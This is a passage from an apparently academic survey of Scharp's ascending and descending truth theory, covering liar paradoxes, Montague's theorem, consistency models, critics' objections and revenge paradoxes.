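- The sentence L* is true if and only if L* is not true, or snow is white but "snow is white" is not true.

The claim about snow and the claim about L* cannot both hold. The claim about snow rules out the second half of L*, leaving an ordinary liar sentence, so the claim about L* contradicts itself. Bacon objected that Scharp's approach does not determine which claim to reject. Scharp replies that the claim about snow is grounded and therefore safe, but the claim about L* is unsafe in the model he intends for his theory.

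This settles Bacon's case, but groundedness is only a sufficient condition for safety. Scharp insists that many ungrounded sentences, such as "No sentence is both true and false", cause no paradox. ADT has no general method for deciding which ungrounded sentences are safe.

### The two liars

Let δ be a name for the sentence "δ is not descending true". This is the descending liar.

1. Suppose that δ is descending true.
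2. By T-Out, δ holds, so δ is not descending true.
3. The supposition has led to its own denial, so δ is not descending true.

Line 3 is δ, so we have proved δ. In the old paradox, the next step used T-In to conclude that the sentence is true. Descending truth lacks T-In, so we can't take that step here. Ascending truth has T-In, so δ is ascending true. The descending liar is therefore unsafe, because it is ascending true but not descending true.

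Let α be a name for "α is not ascending true", the ascending liar.

1. Suppose that α is not ascending true.
2. That is what α states, so α holds, and by T-In α is ascending true.
3. The supposition has led to its own denial, so α is ascending true.

This time line 3 is the negation of α, so we have refuted α. To get a paradox, we would have to move from "α is ascending true" to α itself, but ascending truth lacks T-Out. α is not descending true either, because α would then follow by D1, and we have just refuted it. So the ascending liar is refutable, but it is unsafe because it is ascending true and not descending true.

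In the derivation for each of these sentences, the contradiction arises under a supposition, which is then rejected in the theory. Neither derivation uses safety, which serves only to classify the sentences afterwards. The derivations therefore do not support Elohim's claim that these sentences yield contradictions and that Scharp then tries to block them by introducing safety.

Curry's paradox uses the sentence "If this sentence is descending true, then 0 = 1", which is also provable but unsafe. If it is descending true, then it holds, and so 0 = 1. This reasoning proves the sentence. But without T-In, we again cannot conclude that it is descending true, so we cannot derive 0 = 1.

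As with the projector and the blackboard, where a sentence appears can also make it unsafe. Section 13.9.2 of Scharp's draft contains a sentence that starts with "Every" and says that no sentence in section 13.9.2 starting with an "E" is descending true. It is the only sentence there that starts with an "E", so it happens to be a descending liar. Scharp adds that it would not have been ascending true if it had appeared anywhere else. That seems to be a slip, because the section would then contain no sentences starting with an "E", and in classical logic a generalisation about an empty class holds trivially.

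Ripley describes ADT as combining two treatments of the liar found in older theories that keep classical logic. Some of these theories count both the liar and its negation as true (a "glut"), while others count neither as true (a "gap"). In ADT, both δ and ¬δ are ascending true, and neither is descending true. Ripley observes that δ and ¬δ therefore have the same status, even though ADT proves one and refutes the other.

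### Montague's theorem

The liars cause no trouble because each successor lacks one of the two principles. Montague's theorem, published in 1963, creates a further difficulty for descending truth alone. In Scharp's 2018 formulation, it shows that four principles which anyone would want for descending truth cannot all be correct:

- **Logic:** every logical truth is descending true.
- **Preservation:** whatever follows logically from descending true sentences is descending true.
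- **T-Out:** if D⟨p⟩, then p.
- **Descending true T-Out:** every instance of T-Out is itself descending true.

The descending liar again supplies the proof.

1. "If δ is descending true, then δ is not descending true" is descending true. (It is the instance of T-Out for δ, so this follows from descending true T-Out.)
2. "If q implies not-q, then not-q" is a logical truth. So the instance of it that concerns "δ is descending true" is descending true. (Logic.)
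3. "δ is not descending true" follows by modus ponens from the sentences in lines 1 and 2, so it is descending true. (Preservation.)
4. The sentence quoted in line 3 is δ, so δ is descending true.
5. So δ is not descending true. (T-Out, from 4.)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Montague stated his result for an arbitrary predicate and assumed a weak theory of arithmetic, which guarantees that a sentence like δ exists. Philosophers have mostly discussed the theorem in connection with necessity, because the four principles look just as attractive for "is necessary".

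Scharp must give up one of the four principles. He keeps T-Out because it defines descending truth, and he sees no reason to deny that logical truths are descending true. If he gave up the principle that T-Out is itself descending true, his theory would imply that its own central principle fails to meet the standard it describes, which he regards as a form of self-refutation. He therefore gives up preservation.

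Scharp argues that even if he rejected one of the other principles, he would still have to give up the claim that valid arguments always preserve descending truth. Field has argued that no theory of truth in classical logic can say that valid arguments always preserve truth, and Scharp thinks that similar reasons apply to descending truth.

That argument is too quick, as the predicate "is provable in Peano arithmetic" shows. Logical truths are provable, whatever follows from provable sentences is provable, and, if arithmetic is sound, provable sentences hold. The predicate therefore satisfies logic, preservation and T-Out. It fails the remaining principle, that every instance of T-Out satisfies the predicate, because arithmetic cannot prove every instance of "if p is provable, then p". So a predicate can have both T-Out and preservation, provided that not every instance of T-Out satisfies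 it. Scharp's choice depends instead on his wish to avoid self-refutation. He remarks that few theorists share his choice, since on nearly all formal theories of truth, read as theories of descending truth, T-Out is not descending true.

Elohim raises a related difficulty about validity. The book endorses Field's conclusion without reconstructing his argument and treats validity as a primitive notion that we cannot define as the preservation of truth. Yet the book later counts an argument as valid if its conclusion has the value 1 at every point of evaluation where all its premises do. Elohim notes that this appears to define validity as the preservation of a value.

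### What giving up preservation costs

The instance of T-Out for the descending liar, δ, is "If δ is descending true, then δ is not descending true". It is an axiom of ADT, so by D7 it is descending true. But a sentence of the form "if q, then not q" is logically equivalent to "not q", so the instance is equivalent to "δ is not descending true", which is δ itself. We can derive each sentence from the other in a single step of logic, yet only the instance is descending true.

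Logicians normally treat equivalent sentences as interchangeable, but in ADT they are not. Scharp considers this unavoidable for anyone who shares his aims. If equivalent sentences always had the same status, either δ would be descending true, which is impossible, or an instance of T-Out would not be descending true.

The loss is limited, however, because a classically valid argument with descending true premises always has an ascending true conclusion, though that conclusion may be unsafe. By T-Out the premises hold, so by classical logic the conclusion holds, and by T-In it is ascending true. Elohim objects that nothing in Scharp's account of validity supports this guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't depend on an account of validity, since the reasoning above proves it within ADT for each valid argument separately.

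If ADT is consistent, it cannot prove the guarantee for all arguments at once. A proof that every theorem of ADT is ascending true would also prove that ADT is consistent, because contradictions are not ascending true and so could not be theorems. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

A valid argument with unsafe premises can even lead in one step from a sentence that is ascending true to one that is not. For example, since δ is unsafe, its negation is ascending true. But ¬δ is logically equivalent to the negation of the T-Out instance for δ, and that negation is not ascending true, by D7 and M1.

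All the axioms of ADT are descending true, but not all its theorems are. If p is descending true, it does not follow in ADT that "p is descending true" is itself descending true. Likewise, if "p is ascending true" is ascending true, it does not follow that p is ascending true.

### Conjunction and the mixed principles

We expect a conjunction to be true exactly when both its parts are true. As Ripley notes, ascending truth and descending truth both keep the direction from the conjunction to its parts (D3 and A4), and neither has the direction from the parts to the conjunction. By contrast, each keeps a different direction of the link between p and the truth of p.

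The missing direction fails for ascending truth. The ascending liar α is unsafe, so α and ¬α are both ascending true. But their conjunction is a logical falsehood, so by A5 it is not ascending true.

Scharp says in the draft that descending truth, like ascending truth, can hold of two sentences without holding of their conjunction. But Bacon found a model in which all the axioms hold and conjunctions of descending true sentences are always descending true, so ADT leaves the matter open. Descending truth does provably violate the principle that a disjunction is descending true only if at least one of its disjuncts is. "δ or ¬δ" is descending true because it is a logical truth, but neither δ nor ¬δ is descending true.

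Scharp recovers the missing principles in a weaker, mixed form. If p and q are both descending true, then "p and q" is at least ascending true:

D⟨p⟩ ∧ D⟨q⟩ → A⟨p ∧ q⟩

The proof is the same as before. T-Out gives p and q, logic joins them, and T-In makes "p and q" ascending true. If "p or q" is descending true, then p or q is ascending true. If p implies q, and p is descending true, then q is ascending true. Scharp proposes that for any pair of successors to truth, every familiar principle about truth should hold for one of them or in a mixed form that uses both.

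Elohim doubts that the mixed principles are enough. Linguists assume that meaning is compositional, so they can work out the semantic value of a complex sentence from the values of its parts. But if the parts are descending true, the mixed principles imply only that the whole is ascending true. And if the parts are unsafe, their statuses do not determine the status of the whole. For example, "δ and δ" and "α and not α" both have two unsafe parts, but the first is provable and therefore ascending true, while the second is not ascending true. The objection applies to the sentences for which Scharp introduced the new concepts, but not to safe sentences whose compounds are also safe, which make up almost everything that linguists study.

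### How Scharp shows that ADT is consistent

Because of Gödel's theorem, Scharp can hope only for a relative proof of consistency. He shows that ADT is consistent if ZFC, the standard set of axioms for set theory, is consistent. He uses set theory to construct a model, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms of ADT hold. Everything that follows logically from the axioms also holds in the model. No contradiction can hold there, so none follows from the axioms.

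Descending and ascending truth are duals, like necessity and possibility, so Scharp starts from logicians' models of necessity and possibility. Such a model contains "worlds", and each sentence either holds or does not hold at each world. In the standard version, a sentence is necessary at a world if it holds at every world accessible from that world. If we read "necessary" as "descending true", these models satisfy preservation, but Montague's theorem rules preservation out.

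Neighbourhood models remove that feature. They give each world a list of sets of worlds, and a sentence is necessary at a world if the set of worlds where it holds is on that world's list. For example, suppose there are four worlds, w, x, y and z, and w's list contains {w, x} and {w, y, z}. Let p hold at w and x, and let q hold at w and y. Then "if p then q" holds at w, y and z. So p and "if p then q" are necessary at w, but q is not, because {w, y} is not on w's list.

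Neighbourhood models still treat logically equivalent sentences alike, because such sentences hold at the same worlds. Scott noticed that this makes the models unsuitable for ADT. ADT proves both δ and "0 = 0", so it proves that they are equivalent. "0 = 0" is descending true, so if equivalent sentences had the same status, δ would also be descending true, which is impossible.

Scharp therefore invented xeno semantics, which combines the lists with accessibility relations that can vary with a sentence's grammatical form. A sentence p is descending true at a world w if, for every world that p's relation makes accessible from w, the set of worlds where p holds is on that world's list.

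In a model with two worlds, a and b, one of two logically equivalent sentences can be descending true while the other is not. The list for a contains only {a, b}, and the list for b contains only {b}. Let s and t be logically equivalent sentences of different forms that both hold at both worlds. The relation for s connects each world only to itself, while the relation for t also connects a to b. At a, s is descending true because {a, b} is on a's list. But t is not, because {a, b} would also have to be on b's list, and it isn't.

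Logicians ordinarily work out whether a complex sentence holds in a model by starting from its simpler parts. But "δ is descending true" just applies a predicate to a name, so it contains no simpler sentence to start from, and the account of descending truth in the model becomes circular. Scharp deals with this by successive approximation, using a technique that Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed for circular definitions. He first assumes that nothing is descending true, applies his clause to get a better estimate, and repeats the process through infinitely many stages.

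Scharp runs the process twice. In the first run, which uses neighbourhood models, some sentences settle and others keep changing. The descending liar holds at the start because nothing is yet descending true. It therefore counts as descending true at the next stage, so it fails there, and the pattern repeats. In the second run, Scharp uses these results to choose the accessibility relations. He connects the unsettled sentences to extra worlds whose lists prevent them from counting as descending true, except for the instances of T-Out, including the one for δ. The second run eventually reaches a stage after which nothing changes, and the axioms of ADT hold there.

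The construction stipulates that the T-Out instance and its equivalent, the descending liar, differ in status. This is legitimate in a consistency proof, which needs only some structure in which the axioms hold, but the model doesn't explain why they should differ. Scharp takes no position on what the worlds and relations mean, and treats them as technical devices. Ripley calls the models "a bit kludgey", though he accepts the result.

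### Bacon's model and the charge of weakness

Bacon later found a much simpler model of ADT, which Scharp describes as minimal and far more elegant than his own. The model gives a second proof that ADT is consistent. It also shows which principles could be added to ADT without contradiction, since any principle that holds in the model is consistent with the axioms, which hold there too.

Scharp concedes that his proof is baroque, but he had aims that Bacon's model does not serve. He wanted to show how his two concepts resemble the pair of necessity and possibility, and how the status of sentences containing "ascending true" and "descending true" might depend on the status of other sentences.

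Bacon uses his model to argue that ADT is very weak compared with familiar axiomatic theories of truth such as KF. Many further principles are consistent with ADT, and Scharp offers no underlying picture to guide the choice among them. One of Bacon's examples is the principle that a conjunction of descending true sentences is itself descending true. Another is that adding or removing a double negation doesn't affect whether a sentence is descending true.

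Scharp answers that ADT already lets us remove double negations, and that he is not ready to add the rest. But the rule for adding double negations also follows if we include the companion form of M1 that he states in the draft. By M1, ¬p is ascending true exactly when p is not descending true. By the companion, applied to ¬p, ¬p is ascending true exactly when ¬¬p is not descending true. So p is descending true exactly when ¬¬p is.

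Scharp's general reply is that he never meant ADT to be a complete theory, and that we should add whatever principles ascending and descending truth need to replace truth in semantics. He is cautious about Bacon's candidates because accepting one principle may rule out others that would be more useful. Before choosing, he would like a complete catalogue of which combinations of principles are consistent, but none exists.

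Choosing principles by their use is reasonable, but this criterion gives little guidance until someone works out what semantics requires. For example, a semantic theory has to cover words like "every" and "some", but the draft has no axioms specifically for them. Scharp is confident that he could add suitable principles. One would be that if a generalisation is descending true, so are all its instances. Another would be that if every instance is ascending true, so is the generalisation. The second fits poorly with the rest of the theory, because a generalisation resembles a long conjunction, and a conjunction of ascending true sentences is not always ascending true. So Bacon is right that the axioms leave much of the behaviour of the two concepts undecided.

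### Axioms and rules of inference

Bacon's other formal objection is to Scharp's response to Montague's theorem. Scharp keeps the axioms descending true but accepts that rules of inference can lead from them to theorems that are not descending true. This makes the distinction between axioms and rules matter more than it usually does in logic, where one can often replace an axiom with a rule or a rule with an axiom.

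Bacon points out that ADT has other axiomatisations, logically equivalent to Scharp's, in which some axioms are not descending true. We can build one by replacing the T-Out instance for δ with δ itself. The two sentences are equivalent, so the new list has the same consequences as the old one, but it contains δ, which is not descending true. D7 must still refer to Scharp's original list. If it covered the new list, it would make δ descending true and the theory would be inconsistent, whereas promoting a theorem to an axiom is normally harmless.

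Bacon also asks why one could not replace all the axioms with rules, such as a rule for inferring p from D⟨p⟩. A theory without axioms has no axiom that could fail to be descending true, so it seems to avoid self-refutation very easily.

In reply to this objection, Scharp accepts that Montague's theorem forces the distinction on him, but says that we can restate the theorem for systems that have only rules. An axiom is then a rule with no premises, and we still face a choice. Either what we start with has the strongest status and inference can lose it, or inference preserves that status and some of what we start with lacks it. He agrees that this restatement depends on assumptions about what a proof is. For other kinds of proof system, we would first have to work out how to state Montague's theorem.

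The reply addresses the proposal to use only rules, since a rule without premises is an axiom under another name, but it does not address the alternative lists of axioms. In the draft, Scharp identifies a theory with the set of its theorems, so two lists with the same theorems present the same theory. It is then a fact about a presentation of ADT, not about ADT itself, that all the axioms are descending true.

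Scharp could still claim, more modestly, that ADT can be presented so that every axiom is descending true. A consistent rival that has T-Out and keeps preservation cannot be presented this way. If all its axioms were descending true, all its theorems would be too, including every instance of T-Out and every logical truth, and Montague's contradiction would follow.

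## Can the two successors do the work that truth does?

A consistent pair of predicates is worth adopting only if it can do what people use "true" for. Speakers use the word to endorse, reject and generalise about claims without repeating them, and semanticists use it to explain what sentences mean. Scharp is mainly interested in explaining meaning, but in his book he claims that ascending truth and descending truth can do both jobs.

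### Endorsing, rejecting and generalising

Suppose a student who missed a chemistry lecture says "Everything she said in the lecture is descending true". Each of the lecturer's claims then follows by T-Out, so the student is committed to all of them, as he would be if he had used "true". To reject the whole lecture, he can say "Nothing she said is ascending true". If any of her claims held, it would be ascending true by T-In, so what he says implies that none of them holds.

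The two predicates are not interchangeable. Calling a sentence ascending true does not commit a speaker to it, because its negation may also be ascending true. Denying that a sentence is descending true does not commit a speaker to its negation, because an unsafe sentence can hold without being descending true.

With generalisations, the choice depends on which way the hearer has to reason. A rational agent, we said, should believe a proposition only if it is true. We want this to imply that one should believe that grass is green only if grass is green. That inference goes from the truth of a sentence to the sentence itself, so "true" has to become "descending true". In Field's example, "If everything the report says is true, the election was stolen", a listener who accepts the report's claims has to go from the claims to their truth. There "true" has to become "ascending true". (The mixed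 principles of ADT follow the opposite pattern, with "descending true" after "if" and "ascending true" after "then". That pattern makes a principle weaker, which is why ADT can prove it.)

The rewritten generalisations are not quite equivalent to their instances. For example, ADT proves the descending liar δ and refutes its negation, so the instances "believe δ only if δ" and "believe not-δ only if not-δ" allow belief in δ and forbid belief in not-δ. The general principle forbids both beliefs if it uses "descending true", since neither sentence is descending true, and forbids neither if it uses "ascending true". For safe sentences, the two versions agree with the instances and with each other.

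### A book that nobody can endorse

The same gap appears when someone tries to endorse Scharp's own work. Ripley imagines a reader who accepts everything in *Replacing Truth* and wants to say so without repeating it. Greenough (2015) raises the same problem in *Conceptual Marxism and Truth*. *Replacing Truth* contains δ, the claim that δ itself is not descending true.

1. Everything in the book is descending true. (The reader's attempt to endorse it.)
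2. So δ is descending true. (δ is in the book.)
3. So δ is not descending true. (T-Out.)

The reader has contradicted herself. Ripley observes that she has also disagreed with the book, which denies line 2. She could consistently say "Everything in the book is ascending true", but that wouldn't commit her to the book's contents.

Rejection fails in the same way. Suppose a critic publishes a pamphlet whose only claim is that δ is descending true. Scharp can refute this claim, which is the negation of δ. But he cannot reject the pamphlet by saying that nothing in it is ascending true, because δ is unsafe and the negation of an unsafe sentence is ascending true.

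The ordinary word "true" works better for these examples. The sentence δ contains "descending true" rather than "true", so we can call it true without contradiction. But applying "true" to its own liar sentence, λ, leads to a contradiction.

### Scharp's reply and endorsement*

Scharp answers that no consistent predicate could do what Ripley and Greenough ask. In Scharp's 2018 account, a device of endorsement E has to meet two conditions:

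- **Endorse 1:** if E⟨p⟩, then p.
- **Endorse 2:** if we can prove p, we can prove E⟨p⟩.

Endorse 1 ensures that a speaker who applies E to a claim is committed to the claim. Endorse 2 ensures that if the claim is assertible, so is the endorsement of it. Scharp cites Montague's theorem to show that the two conditions are inconsistent, but the liar sentence "ε is not E", where ε names that sentence, is enough to show it.

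1. If ε is E, then ε is not E. (Endorse 1.)
2. So ε is not E. (Logic.)
3. Line 2 is ε, so we have proved ε.
4. So ε is E. (Endorse 2.)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. Endorse 2 is weaker than T-In, since it applies only to claims we have proved, but it is still strong enough to produce the paradox.

A device of rejection R has to meet two parallel conditions: if R⟨p⟩, then not-p, and if we can prove not-p, we can prove R⟨p⟩. These conditions conflict for a sentence ρ that means "ρ is R". If ρ is R, then by the first condition ρ does not hold, so ρ is not R. This proves not-ρ, so by the second condition we can prove that ρ is R, which is a contradiction.

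Scharp concludes that the concept of a device of endorsement is itself inconsistent, so we cannot fairly demand that the successors serve as one. He proposes to drop Endorse 2 and calls what remains endorsement*, a label he borrows from Greenough. "Descending true" is then a device of endorsement*, and "not ascending true" is a device of rejection*. There will be some assertible claims that no one can endorse by saying anything assertible about them.

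The proof treats what a theory proves and what its supporters may assert as the same thing. Scharp admits that he would need a separate answer for someone who distinguishes the two. He can't himself call δ provable but unassertible, because he defends ADT against the charge of self-refutation partly by arguing that its unsafe theorems are rationally assertible.

Endorse 1 is a very low standard by itself, since even a predicate that applies to nothing meets it. Axiom M3 makes "descending true" useful, because it allows a speaker who can assert both p and that p is safe to assert that p is descending true. It would be more informative to say that endorsement* keeps Endorse 2 for sentences known to be safe.

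Scharp's reply is a good answer to the demand for a perfect device, and Ripley accepts that no consistent replacement could meet that demand. But in making this reply, Scharp concedes that the successors can't do everything that "true" was supposed to do. Ripley quotes Scharp's unqualified claim that the two "can perform truth's expressive role", which is too strong. The proof also shows only that every device of endorsement must fail on some sentence, which need not be δ. The ordinary word "true", for example, doesn't fail on δ. We could introduce another predicate just to endorse δ, but that predicate would have a liar sentence of its own.

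In practice the loss is small. Someone who knows what δ is can endorse a logically equivalent sentence, the instance of T-Out for δ, which is an axiom and therefore descending true. To endorse the whole of ADT, a reader can say that all its axioms are descending true. Each axiom then follows by T-Out, and the theorems, including δ, follow from the axioms by logic. So the successors fail only when a speaker wants to endorse claims as a group and some of them are unsafe, and few people other than specialists in paradox will ever need to do this.

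Scharp also argues in defence that the successors may not need to serve as devices of endorsement. Greenough asks why a deflationist, who thinks that "true" has only an expressive role, should not adopt the pair for that role alone. Scharp answers that the paradoxes almost never obstruct ordinary communication, so they give no reason to replace truth in that role. This answer makes the problem with endorsement less serious, but it also makes the case for replacement depend on whether the successors can explain meaning.

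### AD semantics for a few sentences

AD semantics, Scharp's successor to truth-conditional semantics, gives each sentence both an ascending and a descending truth condition. According to Ripley, Scharp's full version adapts a style of truth-conditional semantics from Stefano Predelli's work. A much simpler version is enough to show the idea.

A safe sentence such as "Snow is white" is ascending true if and only if it is descending true, and each status holds if and only if snow is white. Likewise, "Snow is not white" has each status if and only if snow is not white.

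Now let β be the sentence "The sentence on the blackboard is not descending true", and suppose that the blackboard contains exactly one sentence.

- If it is "Snow is green", then β holds. Its status depends only on the colour of snow, so it is safe, and it is both descending true and ascending true.
- If it is "Snow is white", then β does not hold and is neither.
- If it is β itself, then β is a descending liar, which is ascending true but not descending true.

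The table gives these results and those for δ. The entries for β are for the case where the sentence on the board is one of the three just listed.

| Sentence | Descending true if and only if | Ascending true if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | snow is white | snow is white |
| Snow is not white | snow is not white | snow is not white |
| β | the sentence on the board is not descending true and is not β | the sentence on the board is not descending true |
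| δ | never | always |
| not-δ | never | always |

The columns match in the first two rows. If we write "true" for both statuses there, we get the ordinary truth conditions. The same goes for any safe sentence, so anything a linguist has used "true" to work out about safe sentences still holds when "descending true" replaces it. This is what Scharp means when he says that AD semantics gives the same results as the old theory in unproblematic cases.

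As the row for β shows, AD semantics can include β, while a truth-conditional theory restricted to avoid paradox would have to leave out the corresponding sentence with "true". The two conditions for β differ only in the circumstance where someone has written β on the board.

Semantics gives Scharp another reason to insist that the axioms of ADT be descending true. He argues that a semantic theory that gave its own principles the same status as liar sentences would make bad predictions about those principles.

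### The liar and its negation

The last two rows of the table are identical, which Ripley considers a serious defect. ADT proves δ and refutes its negation, so according to ADT one of them holds and the other doesn't. Surely they differ in meaning. Ripley states the general principle without using the word "true": if p, and not q, then the sentences p and q differ in meaning. AD semantics gives δ and not-δ the same conditions, so it violates this principle if those conditions are all there is to meaning.

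Scharp could answer that sentences with the same conditions need not have the same meaning. Standard truth-conditional semantics already faces this problem with "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers", which are both true under all conditions. Semanticists can distinguish such sentences by how their parts fit together, and not-δ contains an extra "not". But in the standard theory, sentences with the same truth conditions always have the same truth value. In AD semantics, two sentences can have the same conditions in every circumstance even though one holds and the other does not.

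Adding a third condition to mark the difference would not help. The obvious candidate, a predicate "holds" that applies to a sentence p exactly when p, would obey both T-In and T-Out, so its own liar sentence would make the theory inconsistent.

The theory treats two contradictory sentences the same way, but AD semantics gives different conditions to δ and its logically equivalent instance of T-Out, since only the instance is descending true.

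None of this affects safe sentences. But Scharp also promised consistent and reasonable results for liar sentences, and these are only consistent. Someone who learned what δ means from its AD conditions alone would not know whether to assert it or its negation. As Greenough presents them, the rules that link the successors to assertion make it correct to assert a sentence if it is descending true, and only if it is ascending true, which leaves open whether it is correct to assert δ or not-δ.

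### Compositionality

Elohim complained that ADT is not compositional, because the statuses of a sentence's parts do not always determine the status of the whole. Linguists value compositionality because it explains how people understand sentences they have never heard. A conflict with compositionality would be awkward for Scharp, who criticises rival theories for conflicting with linguistics.

Negation poses no difficulty, since the two conditions for p determine the two conditions for "not p". The failure with conjunction has the same source as Ripley's objection. AD conditions do not distinguish δ from its negation, but whether a longer sentence is ascending true can depend on which of the two it contains. For example, "δ and δ" is always ascending true, while "δ and not-δ" never is.

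Scharp thinks that compositionality should sometimes be given up to keep other principles. According to Elohim, he criticises the logician Solomon Feferman for giving it too much weight. Feferman's notion of determinate truth is compositional, but logical truths and the axioms of his own theory do not satisfy that theory's notion of truth. Scharp would rather count both as true and rely on the mixed principles, such as the principle that if p and q are both descending true, "p and q" is ascending true.

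Elohim, who credits Stephen Read with the point, objects that the mixed principles have descending truth on one side and ascending truth on the other, which makes it hard to build up a long sentence one step at a time. If p and q are descending true, then "p and q" is ascending true. But to add a third part, r, we would need "p and q" to be descending true, and the principle does not provide that. We can avoid the problem in this example because if p, q and r are all descending true, they all hold, so their conjunction holds and is ascending true. But this requires taking the sentence apart completely, and it gives no descending truth condition for the whole.

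Scharp's xeno models suggest another way to keep compositionality. In such a model, "p and q" holds at exactly the worlds where p and q both hold. A semanticist could therefore work out compositionally where a complex sentence holds, then use its grammatical form to determine whether it is descending true. This would also capture a difference between δ and not-δ that their AD conditions omit, since the two differ in where they hold. However, the compositional rules would then apply to holding at a world, not to either of the successors. Scharp treats the worlds as technical devices, so he would have to say much more about them before they could explain meaning.

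For most purposes a linguist can avoid these difficulties by sticking to safe sentences. Ripley notes that if p and q are both safe, "p and q" is ascending true exactly when p and q both are. If the conjunction is also safe, the same holds for descending truth. ADT does not prove that a conjunction of safe sentences is always safe, but Scharp's stipulation that all grounded sentences are safe covers the ordinary cases.

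Bacon's proposed addition, that a conjunction of descending true sentences is descending true, would ensure that every conjunction of safe sentences is safe. Suppose that p and q are safe and "p and q" is ascending true. Then p and q are each ascending true and, because they are safe, descending true. The conjunction is then descending true by Bacon's principle, and therefore safe. Scharp has so far declined to add the principle, but it has a good claim to be included by his own test of usefulness in semantics.

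### Asay's case that both jobs fail

Ripley and Elohim mainly criticize how the successors handle unsafe sentences. In *Irreplaceable Truth*, Asay argues that the successors fail on ordinary sentences too. He renames them "ascendy" and "descendy" so that readers will not assume they resemble truth, and asks how we could find out that "Snow is white" is descending true.

The axioms of ADT do not by themselves settle whether "Snow is white" is descending true. M3 would settle it if we knew that the sentence was safe. But the sentence is ascending true, so by Scharp's definition it is safe only if it is descending true, and we would have to know that already to know that it is safe. Asay, following Bacon, notes that ADT is consistent with the claim that no ordinary sentence is descending true.

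Asay concludes that "descending true" is useless for endorsing ordinary claims. He compares it to the predicate "is believed by an omniscient God who hopes to retire in Kentucky". Whatever such a God believes is so, and we could therefore use the predicate to endorse claims if we knew when it applied. He argues similarly that we cannot reject "Pizza is poisonous" by saying that it is not ascending true, because ADT leaves open whether the sentence is ascending true even if pizza is harmless.

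Scharp had already addressed this in part, by requiring that ordinary sentences count as safe whenever we apply ADT to a language. Asay replies with a dilemma:

- Scharp might simply declare that ordinary sentences are safe. But he has no authority to do so. He can decide what "safe" means, but not which sentences have the property.
- He might instead make it part of the meaning of "safe" that it applies to these sentences. Then anyone who doubted that some ordinary sentence was safe would be misusing the word. Asay considers this ad hoc, and he doubts that Scharp could define a word so that it covers sentences about things that nobody has yet thought of.

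Scharp can accept the second option with little difficulty. Suppose he adds an axiom that every sentence without semantic words, such as "true" and "refers", is safe. The axiom implies that "Snow is white" is descending true if and only if snow is white, but it leaves open whether snow is white. It also doesn't require anyone to understand future sentences, since it picks them out by the words they contain. Similarly, we can say that every sentence of fewer than five words is short without having read them all.

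Asay objects that Scharp might as well repair truth in the same way, by keeping only the principles that cause no paradox. But Scharp believes that speakers have already fixed the constitutive principles of "true", while he can choose them for words he invented. Asay is right that ADT alone does not make its two predicates usable, but Scharp always presented ADT as only part of the theory.

The objection has more force when the claims are about truth, because Scharp has no general test for which ungrounded sentences are safe. A speaker who calls everything a colleague said descending true is therefore assuming that the colleague said nothing unsafe. This assumption is reasonable if the colleague was giving a chemistry lecture, but not if they were speaking at a conference on paradoxes.

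Asay's argument about meaning depends on the same gap. He imagines a language whose sentences are strings of digits. If we learn that "10251021" is true if and only if snow is white, we know what it means. If we learn only that it is ascending true if snow is white, we don't, because it might also be ascending true in other circumstances. And if we learn only that snow is white if it is descending true, we don't know what else its descending truth requires. But if the string is a safe sentence, each of these conditionals becomes a biconditional, and we can learn its meaning from either. This argument therefore adds little to the one about safety.

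Asay also rejects the suggestion that we could keep using the ordinary word "true" to endorse claims. Scharp holds that no property fits the inconsistent principles for "true", so Asay infers that nothing is true, not even "Snow is white". He imagines Ned, who has never heard of the inconsistency view, pointing to the sentence "Free will and determinism are compatible" and saying "That's true". Edna agrees with Ned about free will but accepts Scharp's view of truth. If she replies "Yes, that's true", she asserts something she believes is mistaken. Her reply would be a useful white lie, but Scharp insists that such uses of "true" are legitimate, not a pretence.

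The 2018 replies do not answer this directly. Scharp's comparison with Newtonian mass shows that a defective concept can be useful, which no one disputes, but it does not show that Edna's reply is correct. Asay adds that calculations using Newtonian mass come numerically close to the right answer, whereas no one has said what it would be for calling a sentence "true" to be nearly right. Scharp has to rely here on his separate semantics for the word "true", which allows whether the word applies to a claim to depend on who is assessing the claim.

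Asay accuses Scharp of a double standard. Scharp compares philosophers who reject truth-conditional semantics to people who deny well-established science, yet he must reject it himself if no sentence has truth conditions. Scharp had already conceded to Eklund that he rejects the theory in its strict form, but he regards it as a successful approximation that any better theory has to match. AD semantics matches it on safe sentences, given the axiom about safety.

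Asay also observes that no linguists use the successors. This is unsurprising, because replacing "true" with "descending true" does not change the results for the sentences that linguists usually study. Scharp says that linguists have spent little time on the word "true", and he recommends the change only to the few specialists who want a semantics for languages that contain it.

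## Do revenge paradoxes return against the successors?

Scharp uses revenge paradoxes as evidence against nearly every rival solution to the liar, so his own approach has to avoid them. In *A Revenge Problem Without the Concept of Truth* (2015), Mark Pinder quotes Scharp's claim that "there is no way of generating a revenge paradox for this approach". The claim covers both ADT and the semantics Scharp builds on it, but ADT is much better protected against revenge than the semantics.

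### Revenge against truth-value gaps

A philosopher might hold that liar sentences, such as "This sentence is false", are neither true nor false. This seems to block the paradox, because the argument for a contradiction assumes that the sentence is one or the other. The revenge version is "This sentence is either false or neither true nor false".

- If it is true, what it states holds, so it is false or neither. In both cases it is not true.
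- If it is false, what it states holds, so by T-In it is true.
- If it is neither true nor false, what it states again holds, so by T-In it is true.

Every option ends in contradiction, including the one that the philosopher introduced to escape it.

Inventing a different category does not help. Beall (2007), in *Prolegomenon to future revenge*, imagines a theorist who calls liar sentences "buggers". If buggers are never true, then calling λ a bugger implies that λ is not true, which is what λ states, so λ is true by T-In. If buggers can be true, then the sentence "This sentence is either not true or a bugger" either leads to a contradiction or is a true bugger. The second outcome is odd if the category was meant for defective sentences that we ought to reject. A theorist can also refuse to classify liar sentences at all. Beall calls this quietism and remarks that it avoids revenge only because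 it gives no account of the paradox.

### Beall's three recipes

According to Beall, logicians usually build a theory of truth by constructing an artificial language L with its own truth predicate. They study L in a richer language, the metalanguage, which normally includes set theory. They then claim that English resembles L in the respects that matter. A critic who raises a revenge objection replies that L avoids contradiction only because it lacks some notion that English has.

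Beall gives three recipes for such objections. As Scharp reports them, they differ in where the critic finds the missing notion:

- The theorist uses the notion in the metalanguage to classify sentences of L.
- The metalanguage can express the notion, whether or not the theorist uses it.
- English can express the notion, whether or not the metalanguage can.

In each case the critic argues that L would become inconsistent or trivial if it could express the notion, and concludes that the theorist has not explained how English, which contains the notion, is consistent.

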